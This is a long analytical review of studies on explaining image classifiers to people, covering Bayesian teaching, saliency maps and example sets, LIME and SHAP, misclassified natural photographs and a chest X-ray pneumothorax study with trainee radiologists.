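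In the more recent *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted the choices that the language model GPT-4o would make on behalf of a human user. On average, they overestimated how similar its choices were to people's choices, an error the paper calls anthropomorphic projection. The benchmark was the average human choice rather than a correct answer, so a belief that AI is usually right explains this result less easily. But because the benchmark was an average, the result doesn't establish that people project their own individual judgments.

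Such expectations affect any measurement of an explanation's effect. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) criticizes earlier methods of testing explanations on people for not accounting for belief biases. Yang and colleagues partly accounted for these biases by including people who saw no explanation and by reporting correct answers and errors separately.

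### More doubt about right and wrong answers

The main comparison is between those 76 people and 66 others who saw category names, helpful examples and maps.

| | No explanation | Examples and maps |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Specificity | 32.5% | 44.0% |

All three differences are statistically significant. Yang and colleagues conclude that the explanations improved fidelity by reducing belief projection.

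The explanations seem to have made people more doubtful of the AI in general, and only slightly better at telling which answers to doubt. The odds of choosing the true label fell by about 35 percent when the AI was right and by about 39 percent when it was wrong. If the explanations had mainly helped people recognize wrong answers, the odds would have fallen mostly when the AI was wrong. A fall of 35 percent in both cases would have raised specificity to 42.8 percent, close to the 44.0 percent that Yang and colleagues observed.

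For Yang and colleagues, the most compelling evidence that the maps reduced belief projection is that familiarity had a weaker effect when people saw them. People with maps were more likely to expect an error even on photographs they found easy. However, this happened both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, so on familiar categories the maps also led people to doubt more of its correct answers.

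### What the maps contributed

Yang and colleagues separated the effects of maps and examples by comparing all the conditions with each kind of explanation to all those without it. Maps improved fidelity when the AI was wrong (β = 0.43) and reduced it when the AI was right (β = −0.56). The color overlay and the blurring had similar effects.

These coefficients would raise specificity from 32.5 to about 42.6 percent and lower sensitivity from 85.3 to about 76.8 percent for the people who saw no explanation. The group that saw both maps and helpful examples had a specificity of 44.0 percent and a sensitivity of 78.9 percent. This suggests that the maps account for about 10 of the 11.4 percentage points gained in specificity, though the calculation is rough because the coefficients are averages over many conditions.

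*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022), by three members of the same group, reports the closest thing to a replication. Its preregistered experiment used 89 photographs, 59 of which the AI had misclassified. Forty-one people saw no explanation, and 46 saw maps but no examples. The people without maps chose the true label in 73 percent of trials, about the same as in the 2021 study. Maps raised fidelity on errors by about 14 percentage points and lowered it by about 3 points on correct answers. This is good evidence that the maps help people predict errors even without examples. The smaller loss on correct answers suggests that the size of this loss can vary between sets of photographs.

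### What the examples contributed

Showing examples made no significant difference, either when the AI was right (β = −0.13, p = 0.11) or when it was wrong (β = 0.02, p = 0.49). But this comparison combines the helpful sets with the "random" ones, many of which pointed to the wrong answer, so it doesn't show that well-chosen examples are useless.

Helpful sets did better than "random" sets when the AI was right (β = 0.77), roughly doubling the odds of a correct prediction. When the AI was wrong, the difference was small and not significant (β = 0.06, p = 0.08). The large effect when the AI was right could mean that the helpful sets helped or that the "random" sets misled people. Nearly equal numbers of people saw each kind of set, so the two results can be combined into a rough estimate. Compared with no examples, helpful sets would raise the odds of predicting the AI's correct answers by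 about 30 percent, and "random" sets would lower them by about 40 percent, so the "random" sets would account for more of the difference.

The main experiment does not show how Bayesian teaching compares with picking examples at random from each category, because its examples had scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and randomly picked examples need not. A second experiment did use ordinary random examples, but it measured preference. Yang and colleagues showed 74 people a photograph, its category and two pairs of examples, and asked which pair had influenced the AI's classification more. People chose the helpful pair over a random pair 53 percent of the time, which is slightly but reliably above 50 percent, and over a pair selected to mislead 64 percent of the time. The preference for helpful examples was stronger for unfamiliar categories.

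In the main experiment, examples were also most useful for unfamiliar categories, provided that the AI was right. Someone who can't tell a Yorkshire terrier from a silky terrier can learn the difference from two pictures of each, but a person who already knows what barns look like learns little from two more pictures. On familiar categories, examples made people less likely to predict the AI's correct answers.

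Yang and colleagues describe the two kinds of explanation as complementary, because examples help confirm correct answers in unfamiliar categories and maps help expose errors in familiar ones. Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, gave this as their reason for showing radiologists both. The 2021 results support the idea, though maps exposed errors partly by making people doubt the classifier's answers in general, including correct ones.

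### Where the learner model failed

In the most direct test of the learner model, people did better with examples that had a higher simulated fidelity when the AI was right (β = 0.77), but not when it was wrong (β = −0.01, p = 0.89). The learner model therefore did not identify which examples would help people predict the AI's errors.

One possible reason, though it can't be the whole explanation, is that the learner starts with no opinion about the photograph, while a person can see that it shows a barn. If somebody is 90 percent sure that the AI answered "barn", then sees examples that raise the learner's belief in "flagpole" from 50 to 80 percent, those examples are four-to-one evidence for "flagpole". By Bayes' rule, the person's belief in "flagpole" should rise from 10 to 31 percent. Most people would still predict "barn", but better examples would lead more of them to predict the AI's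 error. The absence of this trend suggests that people interpreted the examples differently than the learner did, or disregarded examples that pointed away from the obvious label.

Yang and colleagues consider the second possibility in an earlier version of the paper. They note that people may process evidence differently depending on whether it confirms or contradicts what they believe, and that the study's learner model does not represent this difference. If people do process it differently, the model was misspecified on trials where the AI was wrong.

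The positive result for correct answers is also less certain than it looks. The regressions allow for differences between participants but not between photographs. Simulated fidelity varies only between trials, and the conditions with examples had just 300 distinct trials, of which only 120 used sets that scored below 0.8. The 62,820 answers from those conditions therefore provide much less independent evidence about simulated fidelity than the same number of answers to distinct trials would.

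Yang and colleagues also defend their learner model by noting that people's fidelity was higher for categories that the classifier labels more accurately, which suggests that people and the network find the same categories difficult. But two learners can find the same categories difficult and still learn different things from the same four photographs.

In the published paper, Yang and colleagues call the teacher model "well-calibrated to human users". In the follow-up paper, however, Yang, Folke and Shafto write that the earlier learner model's predictions correlated only weakly with human answers. They add that the earlier study argued that people think about an AI as they think about other agents, but did not build this idea into the learner model. Their new learner model starts from people's own expectations of the AI.

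### How often the AI is wrong

The overall gain in fidelity depends on the proportion of errors in the experiment. If a is the AI's accuracy, overall fidelity is

a × sensitivity + (1 − a) × specificity.

If the classifier is right one third of the time, as in the experiment, this gives 50.1 percent without explanations and 55.6 percent with them, close to the reported 49.8 and 55.0 percent. Most classifiers that people rely on are right much more often. If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same at other levels of accuracy, the results would be as follows.

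| AI's accuracy | Fidelity without explanation | Fidelity with examples and maps | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 50.1% | 55.6% | +5.5 |
| 50% | 58.9% | 61.4% | +2.5 |
| 64% | 66.3% | 66.3% | 0 |
| 75% | 72.1% | 70.2% | −1.9 |
| 90% | 80.0% | 75.4% | −4.6 |
| 99% | 84.7% | 78.6% | −6.2 |

Explanations raise specificity by 11.4 points and lower sensitivity by 6.4, so the gain and the loss cancel out when the AI's accuracy is about 64 percent. If the AI is more accurate than that, people would predict it better without the explanations. The modified network is 52.9 percent accurate over all 1,000 categories, so explanations would improve people's predictions of it, but only by about 2 points.

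Sensitivity and specificity might change in practice. People who used a reliable classifier and saw its answers would probably learn to trust it more, and the photographs that a better classifier gets wrong may be harder for people too. So the calculation can't predict the result for any particular system, but it does show that a gain in fidelity on this mix of trials might not carry over to a more accurate AI.

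Overall fidelity is a poor measure on such a mix. One option was always the true label, so a participant who recognized every photograph and always chose the *other* label would have had a fidelity of 67 percent. That is 12 points higher than the group with full explanations, and it requires no understanding of how the classifier works.

### Errors and oversight

Yang and colleagues answer the objection that their experiment contained too many classifier errors by saying that they want people to be able to scrutinize and audit AI systems. They describe the lower sensitivity as a minor drawback of greater vigilance. In their general account of the method, Yang, Folke and Shafto add that an explanation can only show a benefit where the user's beliefs about the AI are wrong. People who project their own beliefs onto the AI already predict most of its correct answers, so an experiment needs errors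 to test whether an explanation has taught them anything.

This is a good reason to include many errors and to report specificity separately. Whether the explanations would help an auditor depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with the effort a needless check takes. Suppose an AI with 90 percent accuracy labels 1,000 images, and an auditor checks every image on which they expect an error. At the study's specificity and sensitivity, an auditor without explanations would check about 165 images and find 33 of the 100 errors. With explanations, the auditor would check about 234 images and find 44. The extra 69 checks find about 11 more errors, while checking 69 more images at random would find about 6. The extra checks could well be worth the effort in a hospital, but probably not for sorting holiday photographs.

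Even so, people who saw the explanations predicted only 44 percent of the classifier's mistakes, which is low for oversight. Yang, Folke and Shafto suggest that developers in areas such as law and medicine could set a minimum standard before using an explanation, for example that users must catch 95 percent of the AI's mistakes.

The task also differs from most auditing because participants never saw the AI's answer. An auditor who knows the true label and sees the AI's label needs no explanation to notice when they differ. Predicting errors is more useful for deciding beforehand which kinds of cases to leave to the AI. Yang, Folke and Shafto give the example of a chief radiologist who wants to know which images the AI can classify automatically and which should go to a radiologist. In that situation, doubting correct answers is also a problem, because radiologists then spend time on images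 the AI could have handled.

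## Images that fool a classifier, and whether parts of an explanation can be tested separately

Yang and colleagues needed 15 conditions and 631 people to measure the effects of examples and maps, and each new kind of explanation would need another experiment. Yang, Folke and Shafto propose a way to avoid much of this work in their general account of Bayesian teaching. They argue that every method for explaining a model has four parts: a target inference, an explanation, a learner model and a teacher model. Researchers could test the parts separately, then combine those that passed into new methods without testing each combination. For example, five options each for the target, the explanation and the learner model give 125 combinations but only 15 parts to test.

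Yang, Folke and Shafto leave combining the parts of an explanation to future research. But an experiment with photographs that fool a classifier gives some idea of what to expect, because it measured the effects of examples and maps separately and together.

### LIME, SHAP and MMD-critic as teaching

To support their claim, Yang, Folke and Shafto divide several well-known methods into the four parts, although their designers did not present them as teaching.

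Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which approximates a classifier near one input with a weighted sum. For an image, LIME grays out random patches, records the classifier's output for each altered version, and finds weights that predict the output from which patches are visible. Versions closer to the original influence the fit more. The person sees the patches that contributed most to the label.

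SHAP also gives each feature of an input a weight. Lundberg and Lee (2017) prove in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that only one set of weights meets three conditions. The weights must add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, a missing feature must get a weight of zero, and a feature's weight must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

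In *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) designed MMD-critic to summarize a dataset with typical items, called prototypes, and items that the prototypes represent poorly, called criticisms. The score for a set of prototypes is higher when they resemble much of the dataset and lower when they resemble each other. It therefore accounts for variety, which the score in the study of children's faces did not.

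| | LIME | SHAP | MMD-critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target inference | The classifier's decision boundary near one input | The model's output for one input | The distribution of the images in a category |
| Explanation | Weights of a linear formula | A weight for each feature | A small set of images |
| Learner model | Scores how well the formula's boundary matches the classifier's | Adds up the weights, subject to the conditions | Scores how well the set's distribution matches the category's |
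| Teacher model | Picks the best score | Picks the only solution | Picks the best score |

Criticisms don't fit this scheme well. Yang, Folke and Shafto describe them as images chosen to make the learner's distribution differ as much as possible from the target, which is the opposite of what a teacher should want. They make more sense for a learner who has already seen the prototypes and treats the criticisms as exceptions, but the decomposition includes no such learner. People may well learn this way. Jitkrittum (2017) reproduces results from a pilot study in slides on the MMD-critic paper. People sorted images into groups with 87.5 percent accuracy when they saw prototypes and criticisms, 75 percent with prototypes alone and 55 percent with random examples. The study had four participants, so these differences are only suggestive.

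### Almost any method fits

It is easy to rewrite a method as teaching. Most methods choose the explanation x that minimizes a loss L(x), a number that measures how badly the explanation matches the model, often plus a penalty C(x) for complexity. To turn the loss into a learner, define the learner's belief in the target as

P_L(Θ|x) = e^(−L(x)).

A loss of 0 then becomes a belief of 1, and a loss of 0.69 becomes a belief of about 0.5. If the prior weight P(x) is proportional to e^(−C(x)), the teacher's score is proportional to e^(−(L(x) + C(x))). The explanation with the highest score therefore has the lowest loss plus penalty, so it is the one the method would have chosen anyway. This works for any loss that is never negative and requires no knowledge of people, so LIME's fit with the scheme is not evidence that LIME models a human learner.

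Other researchers have unified the same methods without modeling a learner. *Explaining by Removing* describes 26 methods, including LIME and SHAP, by how they remove features, which model behavior they explain and how they summarize each feature's influence. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight methods approximate a model with a simpler one near a given input. In their analysis, LIME and KernelSHAP, a way of calculating SHAP's weights, differ only in how much they count each altered version of the input. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) still uses this account.

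An example from Lundberg and Lee shows how much the weighting matters. A sickness score is 5 for a patient with either a fever or a cough, 2 for a patient with both and 0 for a patient with neither. For a patient with both, SHAP averages each symptom's effect on the score over the two orders in which the symptoms could be added. Fever adds 5 if it comes first and subtracts 3 if it comes after the cough, so its weight is 1. The cough's weight is also 1, and the two weights add up to the score of 2.

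LIME could give a different answer if it counted only versions close to the original. It would then leave out the patient with neither symptom and fit the other three cases exactly, with a constant of 8 and a weight of −3 for each symptom. Someone using this formula would correctly expect a score of 5 for fever alone but would wrongly expect 8 for a healthy patient. With SHAP's weights, the same person would be right about the healthy patient but would wrongly expect 1 for fever alone.

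Han and colleagues prove more generally that if the simple formula can't reproduce the model everywhere, an explanation that is accurate in one neighborhood of cases must be inaccurate in another. Their account can therefore help a designer choose a method that is faithful to the model where it matters, which the teaching account does not do. But their account doesn't predict what a person will conclude from the explanation.

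### What naming the learner adds

Yang, Folke and Shafto name the learner mainly so that researchers can test it. In the sickness example, SHAP's implicit learner adds up the weights, so people who reason the same way should expect a score of 1 for fever alone. An experimenter could show people the weights and ask what score they expect.

In a different test, Lundberg and Lee described the sickness score to 30 people and asked them to divide the credit between the symptoms. Another 52 people divided a $5 prize among three men who had scored 5, 4 and 0, where the prize depended on the highest score. SHAP gives the men $3, $2 and nothing. People's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or a third method. This is evidence that people would give explanations like SHAP's, but it does not show what they would infer from one.

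In the four-part decomposition of LIME, the learner receives numerical weights, but a person sees highlighted patches. Yang, Folke and Shafto acknowledge in a footnote that choosing what to highlight is, strictly speaking, a separate teaching problem, and they don't specify its learner. Ribeiro and colleagues limited the number of features in an explanation with the person in mind, and they suggested adapting the limit to what a user can handle. In the decomposition, however, this limit belongs to P(x), and the learner model still doesn't describe how people interpret the patches.

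Automatic scores can be poor substitutes for testing explanations with people. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, examined three common scores for saliency maps, all based on how well a map overlaps a box that people drew around the object. The scores correlated poorly with how accurately people judged a classifier's answers when they saw the maps.

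The objection is therefore right that the decomposition alone proves very little. Specifying the learner is useful if researchers then test it, as Yang and colleagues did in the larger experiment. If they had not written down their learner model and compared it with people, they could not have discovered that it failed to identify useful examples of the classifier's errors.

### How to test one part

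Yang, Folke and Shafto compare their proposal to unit tests, which programmers use to check one piece of a program at a time. In their version, every test is an experiment with people, and the parts are only partly independent:

- **Target inference.** Researchers show people several targets with different explanations. If the ranking of targets from easiest to hardest stays the same, they can treat the target as independent of the explanation. Otherwise, they should test the two together.
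- **Explanation.** Researchers measure how easily people process it, although the right amount of detail still depends on the target and the user.
- **Learner model.** Researchers compare its predictions with people's answers, using both explanations that it predicts will help and explanations that it predicts will mislead.
- **Teacher model.** The equation determines this part once the others are fixed, so it needs no separate validation.

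Some combinations are impossible. If the target is a parameter of the model, such as the category means in the study of faces, the learner model must have the same kind of parameter. But Yang, Folke and Shafto expect a target such as the model's label for an image to work with any explanation.

### Photographs that fool a classifier

Folke and colleagues tested examples and maps on natural adversarial images, which are unedited photographs that a person would recognize easily but a classifier labels wrongly with high confidence. People are therefore likely to overlook these errors if they expect the AI to label images as they would.

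The target model was ResNet-50. Folke and colleagues picked 30 categories, from easy to hard for the classifier, and three photographs for each: one that ResNet-50 labelled correctly, one ordinary ImageNet photograph it misclassified, and one natural adversarial image it misclassified. For instance, it labelled an ordinary photograph of an accordion as a vacuum and an adversarial one as a breastplate. They dropped one ordinary error because they found no suitable examples for it, which left 89 trials.

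The 160 participants did the two-alternative task. Forty saw no explanation, 40 saw four examples (two from each category), 40 saw saliency maps, and 40 saw both. The maps came from the same random-mask procedure as in the larger experiment.

The learner model was new. It kept ResNet-50's features fixed and replaced the final layer with Bayesian logistic regression, which learns how strongly each feature counts toward each of the two labels. Because the learner is Bayesian, it has a range of plausible weights instead of a single set. Folke and colleagues drew 100 sets of weights from that range and averaged their predictions:

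simulated fidelity ≈ (1/100) Σ 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

Here d is the score of the classifier's label minus the score of the other label under one set of weights. If d is 0, both labels have a probability of 0.5 under those weights.

To choose the examples for a trial, the researchers sampled 200 candidate sets and took the first with a simulated fidelity above 0.8. This is quicker than searching for the best set and gives some variety. But everyone who saw examples saw sets that scored highly under the learner model. Without low-scoring or random sets for comparison, the experiment can't test the learner model or show whether choosing the examples this way made any difference.

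Another problem is that the learner's initial beliefs center on weights learned from all of ImageNet, so it already represents both categories roughly as the classifier does. Before it receives any examples, it probably favors the classifier's label, even when that label is wrong. A person who recognizes the accordion starts out disagreeing with the classifier. A simulated fidelity above 0.8 may therefore partly reflect the learner's initial beliefs, and examples that are enough for this learner may be too weak to change a person's mind.

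### What people predicted

Folke and colleagues report their results as coefficients of a logistic regression, which add up to the log-odds of a correct prediction. For an adversarial error without an explanation, the log-odds are −1.06, which corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^1.06), or 26 percent. Maps add 1.01, which raises the log-odds to −0.05 and the probability to 49 percent. The table gives the same calculation for every condition, for a typical participant and category. The last column shows the result expected from both explanations together if their separate effects on the log-odds added up.

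| | No explanation | Examples | Maps | Both | Both, if effects added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial errors | 26% | 35% | 49% | 47% | 60% |
| Ordinary errors | 27% | 32% | 44% | 39% | 49% |
| Correct answers | 97% | 88% | 95% | 88% | 79% |

Without explanations, people predicted adversarial errors about as badly as ordinary ones, but maps helped significantly more with the adversarial errors. Folke and colleagues suggest that the classifier tends to rely on strange features in these images, and that the maps make this visible. This difference may not be robust. In pilot work for *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto found no clear distinction between the two kinds of error and decided to analyze them together.

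That later experiment used the same 89-trial design with new participants. Maps again helped people predict the classifier's errors, though by less than the roughly 20 points here, and again made them slightly worse at predicting its correct answers.

Maps improved predictions on adversarial images two to three times as much as examples did. Folke and colleagues write that the improvement was "about four times larger" for maps, but their own coefficients are 1.01 for maps and 0.46 for examples, a ratio of 2.2. In percentage points the gains are 23 and 10, a ratio of about 2.4. Maps raised the odds of a correct prediction by 175 percent and examples raised them by 58 percent, a ratio of 3.

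### Examples cost more than they gained

Examples made people worse at predicting the classifier's correct answers. They lowered the odds of choosing the true label by about 79 percent when the classifier was right, but by only 37 percent on adversarial errors and 20 percent on ordinary errors. If examples had helped people tell errors from correct answers, the odds would have fallen more on errors. Maps lowered the odds by about 50 percent when the classifier was right, 64 percent on adversarial errors and 51 percent on ordinary errors, so they made people more doubtful in general and somewhat more so on adversarial images. The figures for correct answers need some caution, because at 97 percent accuracy a few extra mistakes change the odds a great deal.

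This weakens the idea that examples complement maps by confirming correct answers. In the larger experiment, examples did so mainly for unfamiliar categories. In this one, people predicted almost all the correct answers without help, so examples had little to confirm and could mostly create doubt.

ResNet-50 labels about 76 percent of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. If people's success rates on ordinary errors and on correct answers stayed the same at that accuracy, maps alone would raise overall fidelity by about 2 points, examples alone would lower it by about 6, and both together would lower it by about 4. Maps would raise fidelity as long as the classifier's accuracy was below about 86 percent, but examples would raise it only below 34 percent.

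### What the results mean for combining parts

Adding examples to maps did not help people on the classifier's errors and made them worse on its correct answers. On adversarial images, people who saw both did about as well as people who saw only maps, and far worse than the 60 percent they would have reached if the effects of maps and examples had added up. On images the classifier got right, they did as badly as people who saw only examples.

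Folke and colleagues did not try to find out why. People may have had too much to look at, since those who saw both explanations also got a map for every example. Or both explanations may work largely by creating doubt, so a second one adds less once the first has made a person suspicious. That would also explain why the combined harm on the correct answers was smaller than the sum of the separate harms.

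The experiment tests Yang, Folke and Shafto's proposal only indirectly. They want to build a new method from parts of old ones, for instance by pairing one method's target with another's explanation, while Folke and colleagues showed people two complete explanations at once. Still, the result is evidence against the simplest version of the idea, in which parts that work alone can be expected to work together. On adversarial errors, examples and maps each helped when shown alone, but showing both helped no more than showing only the maps.

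The proposed test for target inferences could miss this problem. Examples raised fidelity on the classifier's errors and lowered it on its correct answers, but in all four conditions the correct answers were still much easier to predict. A researcher who compared only the rankings of these two groups would therefore conclude that the target was independent of the explanation. A useful test would also have to compare the sizes of the effects and include the combination that people will see.

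An explanation's usefulness can also change with the task. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), maps again helped people predict a classifier's output, but people who saw them were still right only 60.7 percent of the time. Nguyen and colleagues found that examples helped more than maps when people saw the classifier's label and confidence and had to judge whether the label was right. Their images included some that the classifier got wrong because of small artificial changes to the pixels. On ImageNet, people who saw the three most similar training images were right 76.1 percent of the time, compared with 72.6 to 73.9 percent for two kinds of saliency map and 72.4 percent for the confidence score alone.

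Nguyen and colleagues also repeated the experiment with dog breeds, which most people know less well than everyday objects. Showing people similar images lowered their accuracy to 57.2 percent, from 61.7 percent with the confidence score alone. The researchers chose the examples the same way both times, so anyone who had tested only everyday objects would have drawn the wrong conclusion about dogs.

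## Explaining chest X-ray diagnoses to trainee radiologists

Nguyen and colleagues' result with dog breeds suggests that the effect of an explanation depends partly on what people already know about the images. Folke and colleagues also tested Bayesian teaching on eight people with medical training, who predicted how a neural network would diagnose chest X-rays. The participants predicted 6 of 8 diagnoses correctly on average, and they approved of the network more often when it was right than when it was wrong. But the study had no condition without explanations, and participants saw a map of the numbers the network calculates its diagnosis from. The examples may therefore have contributed little to these results.

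The network checks chest X-rays for pneumothorax, a pocket of air between the lung and the chest wall. The air presses on the lung and can collapse it, so a large pneumothorax can be an emergency. On an X-ray, the edge of the lung may appear as a thin line with no lung tissue visible beyond it. This line is easy to miss when the pocket is small.

### From pixel probabilities to a diagnosis

The target model, AlbuNet, learned from X-rays on which radiologists had marked the areas of pneumothorax. It estimates the probability that each pixel of a new X-ray belongs to such an area. It then counts the pixels whose probability exceeds one threshold, and diagnoses pneumothorax if the count exceeds a second threshold.

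This rule gives only a yes or a no, while the teaching equation needs a probability. Folke and colleagues therefore replaced the two thresholds with soft ones. Their version ignores pixels with a probability of 0.05 or less and gives each remaining pixel a score:

score = S(w₁a − b₁) × S(w₂r − b₂), where S(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here a is AlbuNet's probability for the pixel. The number r lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when more pixels remain in the image and when more of them have a lower probability than this one. The highest score in the image is the model's probability of pneumothorax. The four parameters w₁, b₁, w₂ and b₂ set the position and sharpness of the two thresholds.

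For example, suppose w₁ is 20, b₁ is 10, w₂ is 200 and b₂ is 2. The thresholds are then a = 0.5 and r = 0.01. If the highest-scoring pixel has an a of 0.8 and an r of 0.03, the probability of pneumothorax is 0.998 × 0.982, or 0.98. If a is the same but the suspicious area is tiny, with an r of 0.002, the probability drops to 0.998 × 0.168, or 0.17.

If w₁ and w₂ are positive, the highest-scoring pixel is the one with the highest AlbuNet probability, because that pixel also has the highest r. The diagnosis then depends on how high that probability is and on how much of the image has a probability above 0.05. A person can see both on a map of the pixel probabilities.

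The soft version diagnosed 90 percent of X-rays correctly, compared with 86 percent for the original rule. Folke and colleagues used the soft version as the model to explain.

### Fitting four numbers to four X-rays

The learner model uses the same formula and pixel probabilities, but fits the four parameters to four X-rays instead of the whole training set. It therefore starts with everything AlbuNet has learned about individual pixels and lacks only the rule that turns the pixel probabilities into a diagnosis. The target inference is the AI's diagnosis of one X-ray.

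Every teaching set contained one true positive (a pneumothorax the AI found), one true negative (a healthy case it recognized), one false positive (a healthy case it diagnosed as pneumothorax) and one false negative (a pneumothorax it missed). The learner model fits its parameters to the AI's diagnoses, so it treats the false positive as a second positive example and the false negative as a second negative one. Participants also saw the true diagnosis of each example, which the learner model does not use.

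For each X-ray to be explained, Folke and colleagues sampled 10,000 such sets, fitted the learner to each one and calculated the probability it gave the AI's diagnosis. They kept the sets for which this probability was within one millionth of 1 and picked one at random.

The high certainty comes largely from how the learner fits its parameters, so this is less strict than it sounds beside the cut-off of 0.8 in the studies of photographs. Suppose that only the highest pixel probability matters, that the two negative examples have values of 0.2 and 0.4, and that the two positive ones have values of 0.6 and 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 separates them. With that threshold, an X-ray with a value of 0.55 gets a 73 percent probability of pneumothorax if w₁ is 20, and more than 99.9999 percent if w₁ is 300. The fitting maximizes the probability of the four diagnoses, and a larger w₁ always makes them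 more probable, so the predictions move closer to certainty the longer the fitting runs.

A Bayesian learner who considered every threshold between 0.4 and 0.6 equally likely would give the same X-ray a probability of only 75 percent. So near-certainty in this study mainly shows that the X-ray falls on the right side of the fitted thresholds, not that four examples are overwhelming evidence.

The learner model has one advantage over those in the studies of photographs, because participants saw the pixel probabilities it uses. The learner models in those studies used features from inside the network that participants could not see. But every set of examples met the criterion, as in the study of natural adversarial images, so the experiment can't show whether the learner model describes people well.

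### The experiment

Six participants were radiology residents at a London hospital trust, one was a resident in New York and one was a medical student. The residents had worked in radiology for three years on average. Each participant completed three blocks of eight trials online. Every block contained two X-rays of each of the four types, so the AI was wrong in half of the trials.

The first block tested whether participants could predict the AI's diagnoses. In each trial, they first rated from 0 to 100 how certain they were that an X-ray showed a pneumothorax. They then viewed the four examples one at a time, each with its true diagnosis, the AI's diagnosis, the AI's probability and a saliency map. Finally, they saw the saliency map for the original X-ray and predicted the AI's diagnosis of it on a similar scale. They had no time limit and learned after each trial whether they had been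 right.

In the other two blocks, participants saw the AI's diagnosis, decided whether they would certify the AI for similar images, and gave their reasons. One block included examples and maps, the other only the map of the X-ray in question. Folke and colleagues made this comparison fairer by pairing similar X-rays of the same type and randomly assigning one of each pair to each block. They also randomized the order of the two blocks.

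All the saliency maps showed the probability AlbuNet assigned to each pixel, on a scale from black for 0 to white for 1. Unlike the random-mask maps in the studies of photographs, these maps showed exactly what goes into the last step of the diagnosis.

The maps don't show why AlbuNet gave a pixel a high probability. Durak, Aktas and colleagues (2026) warn in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* that some pneumothorax models rely on the chest drains that doctors use to treat the condition. A map would reveal this problem if AlbuNet marked the drain itself, but not if the drain only made AlbuNet more likely to mark the lung nearby.

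### Predictions and the map

The participants averaged 6 correct predictions out of 8, and each scored between 5 and 7. Guessing would give 4 correct predictions. A participant who diagnosed every X-ray correctly and projected those beliefs onto the AI would also score 4, because the AI was right on only four of the X-rays.

The participants were far from perfect at diagnosing these X-rays, though. Their ratings were only about 21 points higher when a pneumothorax was present than when it was absent. People who share some of the AI's mistakes can score above 4 out of 8 by projection alone. In the certification blocks, participants certified the AI in 71 of 128 cases, mostly when they agreed with its diagnosis, which gives a rough estimate of how often they agreed. If they agreed with it equally often in the prediction block, projection would have given them about 4.4 correct predictions,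 so it probably doesn't explain their average of 6.

Folke and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a regression that took each participant's own diagnosis into account. Adding the AI's diagnosis clearly improved the fit. For a participant who had rated an X-ray at 50, the coefficients imply a prediction about 31 points higher when the AI had diagnosed pneumothorax than when it had not. The evidence is weaker for a participant who was certain that there was no pneumothorax, which is the situation in which someone has to foresee a false alarm. The difference was then about 12 points, with a 95 percent credible interval from −2 to 27.

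Participants therefore knew something about the AI's diagnoses that they had not worked out from the X-ray alone. They most likely learned it from the map, which they saw just before making their prediction, after seeing four other maps, each with the AI's diagnosis. Someone could roughly apply the AI's own rule by looking only at the map's brightness and the size of the bright area, without knowing anything about lungs. Given how much participants could infer from the map, 6 out of 8 is not especially high.

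The regression results also fit this explanation. When the AI had found no pneumothorax, participants' predictions were unrelated to their own diagnoses. When it had found one, they predicted a positive diagnosis more confidently if they had diagnosed one themselves. We would expect this if participants could tell the AI's diagnosis from a mostly dark map but were less sure when the map had a bright patch. Folke and colleagues instead interpret the difference as a sign that people relied on their own diagnoses when the AI was right but not when it was wrong. However, their regression compares the AI's positive and negative diagnoses, not its correct and incorrect ones.

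Teaching people to read the map could still be worthwhile, and the examples may have helped them see how large and bright an area had to be. Testing this would have required one group that saw maps without examples and another that saw neither. The feedback after each trial may also have had an effect, although participants had little time to learn from it in eight trials.

### Certification followed agreement

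Participants certified the AI in 72 percent of the cases it got right and 39 percent of the cases it got wrong.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Certified | 46 | 25 |
| Not certified | 18 | 39 |

Folke and colleagues call this appropriate trust. But a doctor who saw no explanations could produce the same pattern by certifying the AI whenever its diagnosis matched their own, if they diagnosed these X-rays better than chance. Participants seem to have done much the same. In 16 of the 25 cases in which they certified a wrong diagnosis, they gave their agreement with it as a reason. Six participants reported for every case whether they agreed with the AI, and their decisions apparently conflicted with those reports in only eight of 96 cases.

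Those eight cases are the best sign that the explanations affected people's reasoning. In three, participants certified the AI despite disagreeing with it. Their comments suggest they accepted the overall diagnosis but thought, after looking at the map, that the AI was too confident or not confident enough about another part of the lung. In the other five, participants agreed with the diagnosis but would not certify the AI. Some thought it had focused on the wrong area, and others thought it had done badly on a certain type of case, such as lungs that had been operated on. These are sensible reasons for caution about similar images, and a doctor who saw only the diagnosis could not have given most of them.

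Examples made no reliable difference to certification, but the study could easily have missed a difference of less than about 20 percentage points because each block had only 32 cases in which the AI was right and 32 in which it was wrong. Participants had also viewed at least 32 examples in the prediction block before they reached the block without examples, and they may have remembered what those examples showed about the AI.

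Folke and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was modest and that they tested only one disease and one type of image. They were planning versions for melanoma and breast cancer, and for CT, MRI and ultrasound scans. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, searched the literature up to November 2025 and reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Bayesian teaching is not among the methods they list, but their review also leaves out the pneumothorax study, so it may also have missed any later versions.

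### Prototypes for estimating the age of a fetus

Other groups have since tested whether examples help clinicians, using methods without an explicit learner model. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of models that explain their output by comparison with typical training cases, recommends asking whether clinicians make better decisions with the explanations than with the predictions alone. The pneumothorax study did not make this comparison, and according to the survey, only one reader study of such models with clinicians has.

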